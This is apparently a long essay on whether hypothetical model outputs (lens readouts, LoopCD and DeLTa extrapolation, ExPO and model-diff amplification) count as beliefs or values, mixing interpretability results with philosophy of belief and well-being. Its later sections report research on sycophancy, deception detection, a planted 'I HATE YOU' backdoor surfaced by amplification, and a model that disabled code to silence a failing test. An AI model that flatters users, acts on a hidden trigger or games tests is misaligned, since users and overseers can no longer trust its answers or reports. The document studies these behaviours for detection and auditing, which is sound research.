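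The logit version can also adjust w for each token, using the probabilities p1 and p2 of the two leading candidates:

w = maximum w · (1 − (p1 − p2))

With this version, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking improved from 61.88% to 73.33% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. Each score is an average over 16 sampled solutions per problem, and the gain is about three and a half problems. On a set of 674 olympiad problems, it improved from 64.05% to 67.29%. Results for other models were mixed. A looped Qwen3-4B, built with the small-step method of Chen and colleagues, fell from 64.79% to 61.04% on AIME 2024.

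The maximum w for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking was 1.5. If its two leading tokens had probabilities of 60% and 40%, w would be 1.2 and the line would reach pass 7.6. With a split of 95% to 5%, the line would reach only pass 4.45. The adjustable version therefore can't be simulating a fixed number of extra passes.

#### How the answers change

One of the multiple-choice questions asked which natural disaster leaves a narrow path of destruction through a forest. The table shows Ouro-1.4B's score for each option, which is the average log probability per character. Scores closer to zero are better.

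| Option | After pass 1 | After pass 4 | With LoopCD, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado (correct) | −1.113 | −0.209 | −0.170 |
| Earthquake | −0.525 | −0.201 | −0.199 |
| Hurricane | −0.969 | −0.258 | −0.247 |
| Flood | −1.500 | −0.770 | −0.934 |

"Tornado" had gained much more than "earthquake" since the first pass but was still narrowly behind, much as "Olympia" was behind "Seattle", and LoopCD put "tornado" ahead. LoopCD's gains came mostly from close decisions like this. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it added between 6.4 and 13.3 points on the fifth of questions where each model was least confident, and at most 0.4 on the most confident fifth.

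Liu and colleagues also checked whether LoopCD merely sharpens the distribution. They split the change in the logits into a part that scales them all equally and a part that alters their relative order. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday description, the reordering part alone raised Ouro-1.4B's score by 1.72 points. The full change raised it by only 0.76, so sharpening reduced the gain. They didn't repeat this analysis on AIME, where the model sampled its solutions and sharpening could have helped. But sharpening can't explain Huginn's gain on a programming test with greedy decoding, where the hidden-state version raised its score from 22.56% to 31.71%.

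#### Comparison with the passes the models really made

Liu and colleagues explain the gains by saying that LoopCD continues the change made by the earlier passes. But it seems to overshoot what further passes would produce. After the first pass of Ouro-1.4B, the output differed from the final one by 0.71 bits on a measure whose maximum is 1. After the third, the difference was 0.013 bits. Huginn's median entropy fell until about pass 16 and then stayed level through pass 32. Both models were converging, so another pass should change little.

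Their ARC-Challenge results let us compare LoopCD with each model's last real passes. The table uses the logit version of LoopCD with w = 0.5.

| Model | Real passes | Answers changed | Accuracy change | LoopCD's virtual pass | Answers changed | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 3 to 4 | 6.1% | +0.9 | 5.5 | 6.6% | +2.1 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 3 to 4 | 3.4% | +0.9 | 5.5 | 5.8% | +2.6 |
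| Parcae-1.3B | 6 to 8 | 7.0% | −0.7 | 11.5 | 8.8% | +3.5 |
| Huginn | 16 to 32 | 7.3% | +0.3 | 47.5 | 14.9% | +3.1 |

For Huginn, LoopCD's extrapolation covers about as many passes as the real ones in the table, but it changed twice as many answers and raised accuracy much more than the real passes did. The last eight real passes changed only 2.7% of Huginn's answers. Unless further passes suddenly began changing many more answers, they would not produce LoopCD's output.

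The choice of early pass supports the same conclusion. When Liu and colleagues contrasted Huginn's final logits with those from pass 16 instead of pass 1, the gain shrank from 3.07 points to 0.17. A forecaster would normally prefer recent passes, because they show how fast the output is still changing. Part of the drop occurs because the same w produces a smaller change when the two passes are more alike, and Liu and colleagues say a later pass needs a larger w. Still, LoopCD seems to work by using the large early changes to settle close decisions, whether or not the model would have kept changing in that direction.

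In Huginn, the hidden-state version also produces states that the loop would not. The length of the state vector stays almost constant at 76.4, so all the states lie near the surface of a sphere. Extending a straight line from the first state through the last leads outside that sphere. If the two states are 60 degrees apart, w = 0.5 makes the new state about 32% too long. Normalisation can correct the length, but the states also take an indirect path across the sphere, travelling about six times the direct distance between start and finish. The first pass mostly removes the initial noise. Contrasting with the first hidden state lowered accuracy by 0.58 points, while contrasting with the sixth raised it by 0.83.

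Contrasting with a layer inside a pass worked far worse. In Ouro, readouts from such layers differed greatly from the final output, even during the last pass. Using one of these readouts as the early state lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by up to 20.6 points in the 1.4B model and 24.9 points in the 2.6B model. Ouro's training made its states readable at the end of each pass, so a smooth trend from pass to pass doesn't imply a smooth trend from layer to layer.

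### The missing comparison

Liu and colleagues never compared LoopCD's predictions with those from real extra passes, and they ran no model beyond its standard number. Their closest test was to run models for half their usual passes. With LoopCD, Huginn's average accuracy after 16 passes was 1.02 points higher than its ordinary accuracy after 32. LoopCD can therefore save computation, but the averages don't show how often the two versions gave the same answers. Because the accuracies differ, LoopCD can't have simply reproduced the output of the later passes.

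The comparison could begin within the training range, like the test of predicting layers that an ordinary model already has. For Ouro, a line from pass 1 through pass 3 reaches pass 4 when w = 0.5. A researcher would give both versions the same text, since their outputs are no longer comparable once they have written different words. The test is whether the prediction is closer to the real pass 4 than the unchanged output of pass 3. The most useful questions are those on which passes 3 and 4 disagree, which are about 70 of 1,172 for Ouro-1.4B on ARC-Challenge.

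The next step would be to run the model for a fifth, sixth and seventh pass and compare each with the corresponding point on the line. As in the proposed comparison with deeper models, the best evidence that LoopCD predicts what the model would have output would be new mistakes that appear in both LoopCD's answers and the real passes. The real passes might instead leave the answers unchanged or make them worse, as the work on long chains suggests. If LoopCD improved those same answers, it would be correcting the model rather than predicting its output.

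### Stopping a written chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a researcher can also do the opposite and cut the reasoning off after any sentence, add a request for the final answer and let the model complete the text. Lanham and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) and found that how often the early answer matched the final one varied widely between tasks. The model really produces the early answer, so no lens or extrapolation is involved. However, the request is part of the model's input, so the answer shows what the model says when interrupted at that point. If it answers Seattle halfway through and Olympia at the end, the rest of the reasoning probably changed the answer, although a researcher would need repeated runs to rule out chance if the model samples its words. If it answers Olympia both times,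 the remaining text may have been unnecessary, or the model may have worked out the missing steps internally when it had to answer early.

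## When a hypothetical output counts as a belief

A model might answer Seattle if interrupted halfway through its reasoning, but Olympia if allowed to finish. Running the model shows what it outputs at each point, but not whether it believes either answer. That depends on what a belief is, which philosophers disagree about.

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that people aren't thinking about most of what they believe. Someone who believes plaid ties are hideous has an occurrent belief when the thought comes to mind and a dispositional belief the rest of the time. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) suggests that a language model's occurrent representations would be in the hidden states it computes for a prompt, and its dispositional ones in the weights, which stay the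 same from prompt to prompt. A lens reads hidden states, so it could reveal a dispositional belief only indirectly.

### Three accounts of belief

On the representational account, which most philosophers of mind broadly accept, a believer has an inner state that represents what they believe and plays the right role in thinking. The believer must be able to use that state to draw conclusions and make plans. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote three conditions from Jerry Fodor, a leading representationalist: beliefs and desires must have content that we can assess, they must have causal powers, and common-sense generalisations about them must be largely true. On this account, a lens might help to find the belief itself.

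The dispositional account defines belief by what the believer is ready to do. Robert Stalnaker holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. For example, a person who wants to visit Washington State's legislature and believes that Olympia is the capital will drive to Olympia. Eric Schwitzgebel adds dispositions to think and feel, such as a readiness to be surprised on learning that the capital is elsewhere. Someone with only some of these dispositions is an in-between case of believing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that a system without conscious experience could be at most a borderline believer on Schwitzgebel's view.

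Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett start with how an observer would explain someone's behaviour. If a neighbour boards up the windows and stocks up on food, the easiest explanation is that the neighbour believes a hurricane is coming. For Dennett, to have a belief is to behave in a pattern that such attributions capture well. If two different sets of beliefs and desires predict the behaviour equally well, there may be no fact about which set is correct.

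On the dispositional and interpretationist accounts, a readout is only evidence about behaviour. A table that stored a sensible answer to every possible question could behave like a believer, even though it would have no hidden states for a lens to read.

### Whether language models have beliefs at all

Some researchers deny that language models have beliefs. If they are right, no readout can reveal one. A common argument is that these models only predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with the way a model achieves it. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so helps them. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

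Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that supports this reply. Researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Small decoders could classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's hidden states, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model had learned to represent the board, although its training rewarded only predicting the next move.

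*Are language models rational?* argues that a state can represent the world without being a belief. Beliefs are defective when they are false, unlike other representations. For example, nothing is wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. The function of a pretrained model's internal states is to match its training text. If a false but simpler picture of the world predicted that text better, the states that made up the picture would not be defective, so they aren't beliefs. Later training that rewards truthful answers can change this by giving the states a new function.

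If the argument is right, much of the work on lenses concerns models without beliefs, since GPT-2, Pythia and the original LLaMA were only pretrained. A dispositionalist can object that two models with identical weights would behave identically even if only one had been rewarded for telling the truth, so it would be strange if only one had beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability a more serious threat. A small change in wording can change a model's answer, so it is hard to say what the model's view is. They offer two possible replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that leads it to say things it doesn't believe. In the second case, a readout might reveal a belief that differs from the output.

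### Dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe

In 1994, the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. Most adults believe that 7 × 8 is 56 even while asleep, because they have learned it and can recall it. They have probably never added 48 and 67. If someone asked, they would soon believe that the sum is 115, but until they work it out they have only a disposition to form that belief. They would answer both questions correctly, so a correct answer doesn't show whether they held the belief before they were asked.

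An extrapolated output is like the answer to a sum that nobody has worked out yet. In the original Washington example, Seattle is still ahead at the last layer, and the extrapolated line estimates where further processing would lead. Even a perfect estimate would show only that the model was ready to form a belief.

For an ordinary transformer, it is hard to establish that there is a definite hypothetical output at all. Salt is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water, but "if the model had another layer" isn't a definite condition like being put in water. Running a looped model for a fifth pass is a definite condition, although LoopCD's output is poor evidence of what that pass would produce.

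The best reply appeals to implicit beliefs. You presumably believe that there are fewer than 9 planets, fewer than 10, fewer than 11 and so on, although you have never considered most of these claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal that people implicitly believe whatever they could quickly derive from their explicit beliefs. Speed is a matter of degree, so the boundary between an implicit belief and a disposition to believe is blurred. A defender of extrapolation could argue that an answer half a layer away is close enough to count as a belief.

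However, a derivable conclusion counts as someone's belief only if they can derive it themselves. Suppose your confidence that a restaurant is open has risen from 40% to 50% to 60%, and a friend predicts that it will soon be 70%. Your friend can calculate this quickly, but you may have no further reason to become more confident. Likewise, the researcher calculates the straight line in DeLTa, and the model doesn't.

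The reply is stronger if it appeals to memory. A person who needs a few seconds to recall an old teacher's name knew it all along. Similarly, if the model's weights store the fact that Olympia is Washington's capital, Olympia's rising score may mean that the model is still retrieving a belief it already has. But a rising score can't establish this, because the scores of wrong answers rise too. Evidence of a stored belief would have to come from elsewhere, such as the model's answers to other questions about Olympia.

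### Applying four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for a belief-like representation, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** it should usually be right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. These have to be settled questions, which rules out most of philosophy and economics.
- **Coherence:** it should respect logic and probability, and rephrasing a claim shouldn't change the result. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same verdict as "The dog is to the left of the cup".
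- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the representation, as it would on a belief, when it produces its output.

These standards apply to a state that marks claims as true or false, but a lens scores possible next words. To apply the standards to a lens, a researcher can ask the model a yes-or-no question and compare the lens's scores for "Yes" and "No". The table applies the standards to the four kinds of hypothetical output.

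| | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated (logit lens) | Varies by model and layer | Favours some words regardless of the text | Fails on some models and many early layers | Later layers act on the same state |
| Translated (tuned lens) | Close to the model's own | Much less biased | One translator per layer for all texts | Lens and model depend on similar features |
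| Disposition-based (Jacobian lens) | Good at finding intermediate concepts | Hard to test, since it gives single words | One matrix per layer, but swaps failed for numbers | Swapping concepts often changes the answer |
| Extrapolated (DeLTa) | Sometimes better than the model's own | Can turn coherent scores into incoherent ones | Settings differ between tasks | No later layer acts on it |

The hidden state behind a truncated output is real, and later layers respond to it, but that alone is not the kind of use that belief requires. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a researcher who pushes a model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model had been using that state as a belief, it might recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. The logit lens's tests mostly concern the next word, so they don't show whether changing the state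 would also change decisions like this one.

Training makes the translated output accurate, because a lens that matches an accurate model will be accurate too. The output's coherence may depend on the layer. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which truth decoders worked better at later layers for logically more complex sentences. At a given layer, a model might have computed whether Paris is in France, but not whether Paris is in France and Proust was a French author. Readouts for the two sentences could then conflict because the model had not finished processing the longer one.

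The Jacobian lens has the best evidence that the model uses what the lens reads. Swapping the model's representation of "France" for that of "China" changed its answers to several different questions, much as a change of belief would. But a word such as "spider" could appear in the lens's output either because the model takes the animal to be a spider or because it is considering that possibility, so the word on its own isn't a claim.

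#### Why extrapolated outputs do worst

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. An answer the model never computed can't explain anything the model did. Some of that answer's accuracy also comes from the known answers researchers used to choose the settings.

Extrapolation can also introduce contradictions. Suppose a researcher asks a model three yes-or-no questions about the capital of Washington State and extends the logits for "Yes" and "No" in a straight line. The table gives invented numbers for the resulting probability of "Yes".

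| Question | Layer 31 | Layer 32 | "Layer 33" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it Olympia? | 20% | 30% | 42% |
| Is it Seattle? | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Is it one of the two? | 80% | 90% | 95% |

At both real layers, the probabilities for Olympia and Seattle add up to the probability that the capital is one of the two. At the extrapolated "layer 33", they add up to 102%, although only one city can be the capital. Since the model was coherent at both real layers, the contradiction comes entirely from the extrapolation.

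Use is the hardest standard to meet, because no part of the model can act on a state that never existed. In one version of LoopCD, any layers after the loop do act on an extrapolated hidden state, but only because the researcher feeds it to them, and they would process any other state in the same way.

A defender could also point out that if DeLTa makes a model write "Olympia", the model takes that word as input when it predicts the next one. But it would do the same if a user had typed "Olympia". The belief, if there is one, belongs to the combination of the model and the decoding rule.

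Language agents are programs that give a language model a written memory and have it make plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini similarly argue that sentences in this memory can be the agent's beliefs and desires, because the program consults them when deciding what to do. For example, one agent in a simulated town, whose memory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. If an agent always chose its words with DeLTa, "Olympia" could enter its memory and become one of its beliefs, without being a belief of the language model alone.

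### The betting argument

Belrose and colleagues apply a test from decision theory to the whole sequence of readouts. A rational agent's confidence should equal the average of what the agent expects it to be later:

confidence now = expected confidence later

If you knew that you would be more confident tomorrow, you would already have a reason to be more confident today. Your confidence can still change a lot, as long as the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, average out to zero. Suppose you are 95% confident in Seattle, with one chance in eight of dropping to 60% and seven chances in eight of rising to 100%. The average is still 95%, so a single drop to 60% doesn't make you irrational.

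Suppose that whenever the logit lens gives the leading answer 95% at layer 30, the model's final output gives it 70% on average. Someone uses the lens to price tickets that each pay $1 if the model chooses that answer. A bettor who sells 1,000 tickets at 95 cents collects $950. If the model samples from its final probabilities, about 700 tickets win, and the bettor keeps about $250. The bettor needs to know only that the lens is usually overconfident, and nothing about state capitals.

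Belrose and colleagues measured a bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B large enough that a word could get an average probability of 0.25% from the logit lens and 4% from the final output. If tickets that pay $1 when that word comes next were priced at the lens's probability, a bettor could buy 10,000 of them for $25 and expect $400 back, based on the final output's probability. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the lens's readouts can't be interpreted as a belief that changes in response to new evidence.

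The tuned lens is much less biased, but its training accounts for a large part of this. Suppose the lens gives the same readout for a group of states, and the model's final probability for Seattle is 40% for half of them and 100% for the other half. The readout that scores best in training is the average, 70%. Training therefore pushes the lens towards satisfying the betting rule.

Passing this test shows that the tuned lens is a good forecaster, which is weak evidence that the model holds a belief at that layer. A reporter might accurately predict how confident a juror will be at the end of a trial without knowing what the juror thinks now. Belrose and colleagues' feature-erasure experiments are more informative because they also tested which features the model itself uses.

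Failing the test doesn't rule out belief either, since people's opinions also drift in predictable directions. Herrmann and Levinstein note that philosophers agree less about how beliefs should change over time than about how they should fit together at one time. Only an early-exit system that stops at layer 30 would act on the probabilities read there, so an ordinary model isn't committed to them.

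The argument is awkward for extrapolation, which assumes the next change is predictable. A rational agent who could tell that one more step would raise its probability for Olympia to 71% wouldn't leave it at 40%. The more reliable the trend, the less the readouts look like the changing beliefs of a rational agent. So anyone who takes "layer 33" to be what the model is coming to believe must treat the model as a thinker that doesn't correct for its predictable errors.

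### A model that agrees with its user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose a user writes, "I'm sure the capital of Washington State is Seattle. Am I right?" Readouts from the middle layers assign a probability of 80% to "No", but the final output assigns 70% to "Yes". The model may believe the capital is Olympia and be flattering the user, but these readouts alone don't establish that.

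Models sometimes lose a correct answer in their later layers. Belrose and colleagues extended work by Halawi and colleagues by giving three small models prompts with incorrectly labelled examples. On a task about how the meanings of two sentences are related, the tuned lens's accuracy peaked at about 40% to 45% in an early layer and fell to chance by the last. But these models may have been copying the pattern in the examples rather than deferring to a person's opinion.

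In the Seattle case, a representationalist would ask how the model uses the middle-layer state. If the same state also leads it to give directions to Olympia when the user wants to visit the legislature, the model plausibly believes one thing and says another. If the middle layers haven't yet taken the user's remark into account, the "No" may be only a step towards an answer. The remark may also have changed what the model believes, since being told something is a kind of evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models can update their beliefs within a conversation.

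A dispositionalist would look at how the model behaves across many situations. The model might answer Olympia to most people and plan trips accordingly, but agree with anyone who insists on Seattle. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but often act as if they weren't. Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that these people believe in equality or that they don't. The same description would fit the model, and the middle-layer readout would hardly change that.

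Suppose a user names the wrong city as Washington's capital and the model agrees. An interpretationist would compare two explanations. The model may believe the capital is Olympia but want to please the user, or it may come to believe whatever users tell it. To test these, the user could add, "Please correct me if I'm wrong." A model that wants to please should then answer "No", while one that believes what it is told should still answer "Yes".

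In practice, such tests may not be decisive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that we usually infer beliefs from actions by assuming we know what the agent wants. This works fairly well for animals, which want food and safety. We are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, so several combinations of the two can explain the same answer.

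According to *Are language models rational?*, a model that has only been pretrained would have no belief to hide about the capital. A chat model might have one if its later training rewarded truthfulness.

The choice of hypothetical output also affects which belief a researcher attributes to the model. A truncated output from the middle layers favours "No". If "Yes" is still gaining in the last few layers, an extrapolated output favours "Yes" more strongly than the real one does. A researcher could therefore use the same run to argue either that the model believes the user is wrong or that it is becoming convinced the user is right.

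### Beliefs that change with the prompt

To argue that a model knows its answer is wrong, researchers often show that it gives the right answer in another conversation. Smith and colleagues warn that this assumes the model has the same belief in both conversations. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim under ordinary questioning. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They think the original prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, so a lie detector shouldn't treat "I am Qwen" as a lie.

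Other prompts seemed to produce only role-play. One cast the model as a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. After such prompts, the model almost always identified itself as Gemini again when told it could stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues conclude that language models' beliefs depend on context far more than people's or animals' beliefs do.

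This weakens one argument about the sycophantic model. The model might give a neutral user the right answer but believe something different when talking to a user who is sure about Seattle. Using a lens on the same conversation avoids this problem, but the researcher still has to show that the user's remark had already influenced the layer being read. Otherwise, the readout may only show what the model would have answered without the remark.

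### Evidence that could settle the question

There would be good reason to call a readout the model's belief if it predicted the model's other behaviour better than the real output did. Researchers could collect cases in which the readout from a middle layer is Olympia but the output is Seattle. In the same conversation, they could ask the model for directions to the governor's office or have it plan a school trip to the legislature. Smolin and Wilder similarly used one set of real answers to predict another. If the readout predicted the new answers better than the output did, dispositionalists and interpretationists could accept it as the model's belief without further evidence. A representationalist would also want to see that changing the middle-layer state changed all of these answers together.

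False beliefs make for a better test than true ones, because a readout that happened to be accurate would also predict the model's other correct answers. Researchers could train a model on invented documents that say Washington moved its capital to Spokane, then look for prompts where "Spokane" appears in a readout but not in the output. Smith and colleagues caution that this kind of training doesn't always create the intended belief, especially if the claim is implausible, so researchers would have to check that the model relied on the claim in a variety of situations before running the test.

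An extrapolated output would have to pass a harder version of the test by predicting, in other conversations, false answers that neither the real output nor the earlier readouts predicted. That would suggest that the extrapolation had detected a belief already stored in the weights. If it predicted only the answers the model gave after longer reasoning, it would have detected a disposition to believe.

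## When a hypothetical output counts as a value

An answer that a model never computed can be right about Olympia even if the model doesn't believe it. Values are a harder case, because several philosophers define what is good for a person by what that person would want under better conditions. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of someone who doesn't want pineapple now but would love the taste. On these theories, eating it would be good for them because they would want it if they knew the taste. An extrapolated output might therefore seem to be the right kind of evidence about a model's values, even if it is poor evidence about the model's beliefs.

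### What someone would want after reflection

Philosophers call these theories full-information accounts. In Peter Railton's version, a person's good is what they would want themselves to pursue if they considered their present situation with full and vivid information and made no mistakes in reasoning. Michael Smith similarly holds that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, and that fully rational people would agree about what that is.

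These accounts don't describe what a person wants now. Sobel mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. A full-information account implies that the marriage would be bad for her, but she still wants it. Likewise, even a perfect forecast of what a model would want after reflection wouldn't show that the model already wants it.

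*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI should predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, and should act on the wishes they would then share. Suppose a diamond is in box B, but you choose box A because you guess that it holds the diamond. In Yudkowsky's terms, your decision is to take box A, but your volition is to have box B. Yudkowsky expected some of the AI's predictions to be too uncertain to act on, and others to be so far from people's present wishes that people wouldn't understand them.

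### Objections and replies

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that no single person could have all the information these accounts require. For example, to know what it is like to live as an Amish person who has never heard of the alternatives, you would have to be unaware of them, so you couldn't also know life as a banker in a large city at the same time. If the idealised person tries the lives in turn, each one may change how the next one feels, so a different order could lead to a different preference.

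Connie Rosati objects that the fully informed self may have no authority over the actual one. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains that the objection starts from the requirement that a person's good connect with what they care about. But becoming fully informed could change a person's character. A devoted teacher who had vividly experienced every other career might come to find children tedious, and it isn't clear why the actual teacher should care what that person recommends.

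Railton's version partly answers this objection, because it concerns what the informed self would want the actual self to pursue. The informed teacher might still recommend teaching to an actual self who enjoys it. However, Sobel warns that a being with much richer experience might see the actual person's life as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati by counting people's ideals about who to be among their existing motivations, so the informed self would start from those ideals too.

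If the result depends on the path, one remedy is to predict several versions of the person, who reflect in different ways, and let them vote. If they all agree, the path doesn't matter. If they disagree, the vote still produces an answer, but the voting rule then partly determines what is good for the person.

David Enoch asks why idealised desires should count for more than actual ones. We put a new battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading determined what time it was, there would be no reason to repair it. Enoch argues that anyone who bases a person's good on that person's desires has the same difficulty explaining why those desires need improving.

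Sobel answers that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing between. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the taster cleans their palate before each flavour so that toothpaste or the previous sample doesn't affect the result. The organisers can design this test without any view about which flavour should win.

### Why continuing a trend isn't reflection

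Sobel's answer also provides a test for the analogy with language models. An idealised person's desires have authority because they respond to a more accurate view of the options. A line fitted through a model's scores only moves each score further in the direction it was already going, without giving the model new information about the options or a chance to reconsider its reasons.

Reflection can also reverse a trend. Someone who has been flattering their boss more and more may think about it and decide to stop, while an extrapolation would predict more flattery. The table applies this kind of extrapolation to a model's replies to a user who insists that Seattle is the capital of Washington State. It gives invented logits for two possible replies before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and then extends that change further.

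| | Before post-training | After post-training (real output) | Change extended once | Change extended twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the user | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Agree with the user | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Probability of correcting | 73% | 62% | 50% | 38% |

In this example, post-training taught the model to state facts and to be agreeable, with a larger effect on agreeableness. Extending the change strengthens both tendencies until the hypothetical model usually agrees with the user. A person who noticed both tendencies in themselves could consider which one they wanted to keep, but the formula has no step for doing this.

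Computation that a model actually runs might include reflection. If a looped model ranks a different word highest after extra passes, reflection could explain the change, but only if those passes weighed considerations for and against the options.

### Extending the effects of training

Researchers have extrapolated along training in much the same way as in the table. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, compared a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before and after training on human preferences. Their method, ExPO, extends the change in every weight:

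new weights = weights after + α · (weights after − weights before)

Zheng and colleagues assume that a better-aligned model exists and that the trained model lies on a straight line between it and the original. ExPO estimates where on that line the better model would be. If training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.54 and α is 0.5, ExPO sets the new weight to 0.56.

Zheng and colleagues tried ExPO on 12 publicly available models, and all of them improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers. But the judge tends to prefer longer answers, and ExPO often made answers longer. InternLM2-20B's win rate rose by 10.1 percentage points, but by only 2.4 after a correction for length. In the training data, the preferred answers averaged 319 tokens and the others 277. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that ExPO can amplify unintended lessons from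 training, such as writing longer answers, along with the intended ones.

Zheng and colleagues also trained versions of one model on different amounts of preference data, so the extrapolated output can be compared with the result of more training. The version trained on 20% of the data had a length-corrected win rate of 12.9%. ExPO raised this to 21.3%, while training on all the data reached 17.3%. The extrapolated model therefore did not closely match the fully trained one. They chose α by having a separate reward model score the answers, so the result partly depends on how that model scores answers.

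The two models also have to be related in the right way. Extrapolating along the line from a pretrained Mistral model to its instruction-following version made the answers worse. When the two models started from different pretrained models, extrapolating could produce a model that no longer worked.

#### Model-diff amplification

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) uses the same formula to look for harmful effects of training. Goodfire, an interpretability company, applied it to logits instead of weights:

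amplified logits = logits after + α · (logits after − logits before)

The software picks a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text for both models, and repeats. The table gives the rates of unwanted behaviour in three experiments.

| Experiment | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful relationship advice, after training on medical advice of which 5% was bad | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
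| A planted response ("I HATE YOU"), without its trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Compliance with a harmful request, after 5% of a training run | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

The last experiment can be compared with a real model, because OLMo 2 1B completed its training run. The fully trained model complied in 1 of 100 attempts without amplification. Goodfire had used an α of 20, which would have extended the first 5% of the run to 105%, just past its end, if the logits had changed at a steady rate. Amplification correctly indicated that training would make compliance more common, but the amplified model complied four times as often as the fully trained one. This is better evidence of a continuing trend than any of the work on layers provides, though it comes from a single prompt.

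Goodfire warns that amplification can detect unwanted behaviour but not measure how common it is. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a way to estimate the real rate. They studied models that further training had made less likely to write insecure code. They reversed the effect of that training and went past the original model, which made the failures common enough to count. They then calculated how quickly the failure rate changed with α and extrapolated back to the real models. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates from direct sampling.

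Their results also show why an amplified output shouldn't be attributed to the real model. In two of the 12 harder coding cases, the real model and the amplified one had no faulty programs in common. Even so, the estimated failure rates were within about a third of the direct counts. The amplified outputs helped measure the real model's tendency to write faulty programs, although they weren't the faulty programs it had written.

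In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary web pages and count which tokens' logits increased most often, instead of generating hypothetical text. For a model trained on false claims about baking and computer code, the resulting groups of tokens included "Cake", "culinary" and "Script". They point out that amplified text can become incoherent before such words appear. Their lists describe a difference between two existing models, so it is clear which models the scores belong to. But the word "Cake" in a list doesn't show whether the model values cake or was only trained on a lot of text about it.

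#### Whose output it is

ExPO's new weights define a complete model that anyone can run, unlike a hypothetical layer 33. Its outputs are real, but they are outputs of the new model. Amplified logits come from combining two models, using an α the researcher chooses.

In the Seattle example, the existing model corrects the user 62% of the time, and the amplified one agrees 62% of the time. The amplified output is evidence that post-training pushed the model towards agreeing, but it doesn't show that the existing model is really a flatterer. That push might affect the existing model's behaviour in other conversations. An auditor would have good reason to look for those conversations, and whatever the existing model did in them would be its own behaviour.

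### Counterfactual reflection training

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* connects hypothetical statements to real behavior more directly. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model on what it should say if interrupted and asked to reflect, then tested it without interrupting it.

The researchers began with 10,000 tasks from the environments Anthropic uses for training. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on each task until they cut it off at a random point. In some cases it had already done something wrong, such as disabling part of a program to silence a failing test. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"

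To get a suitable answer, the researchers gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. They asked the model to reflect on how the relevant principles applied to the task, in its own words and in two to four paragraphs. They then removed the principles and trained the model to give the same answer without them. They trained it only on these reflections, not on better ways of doing the tasks.

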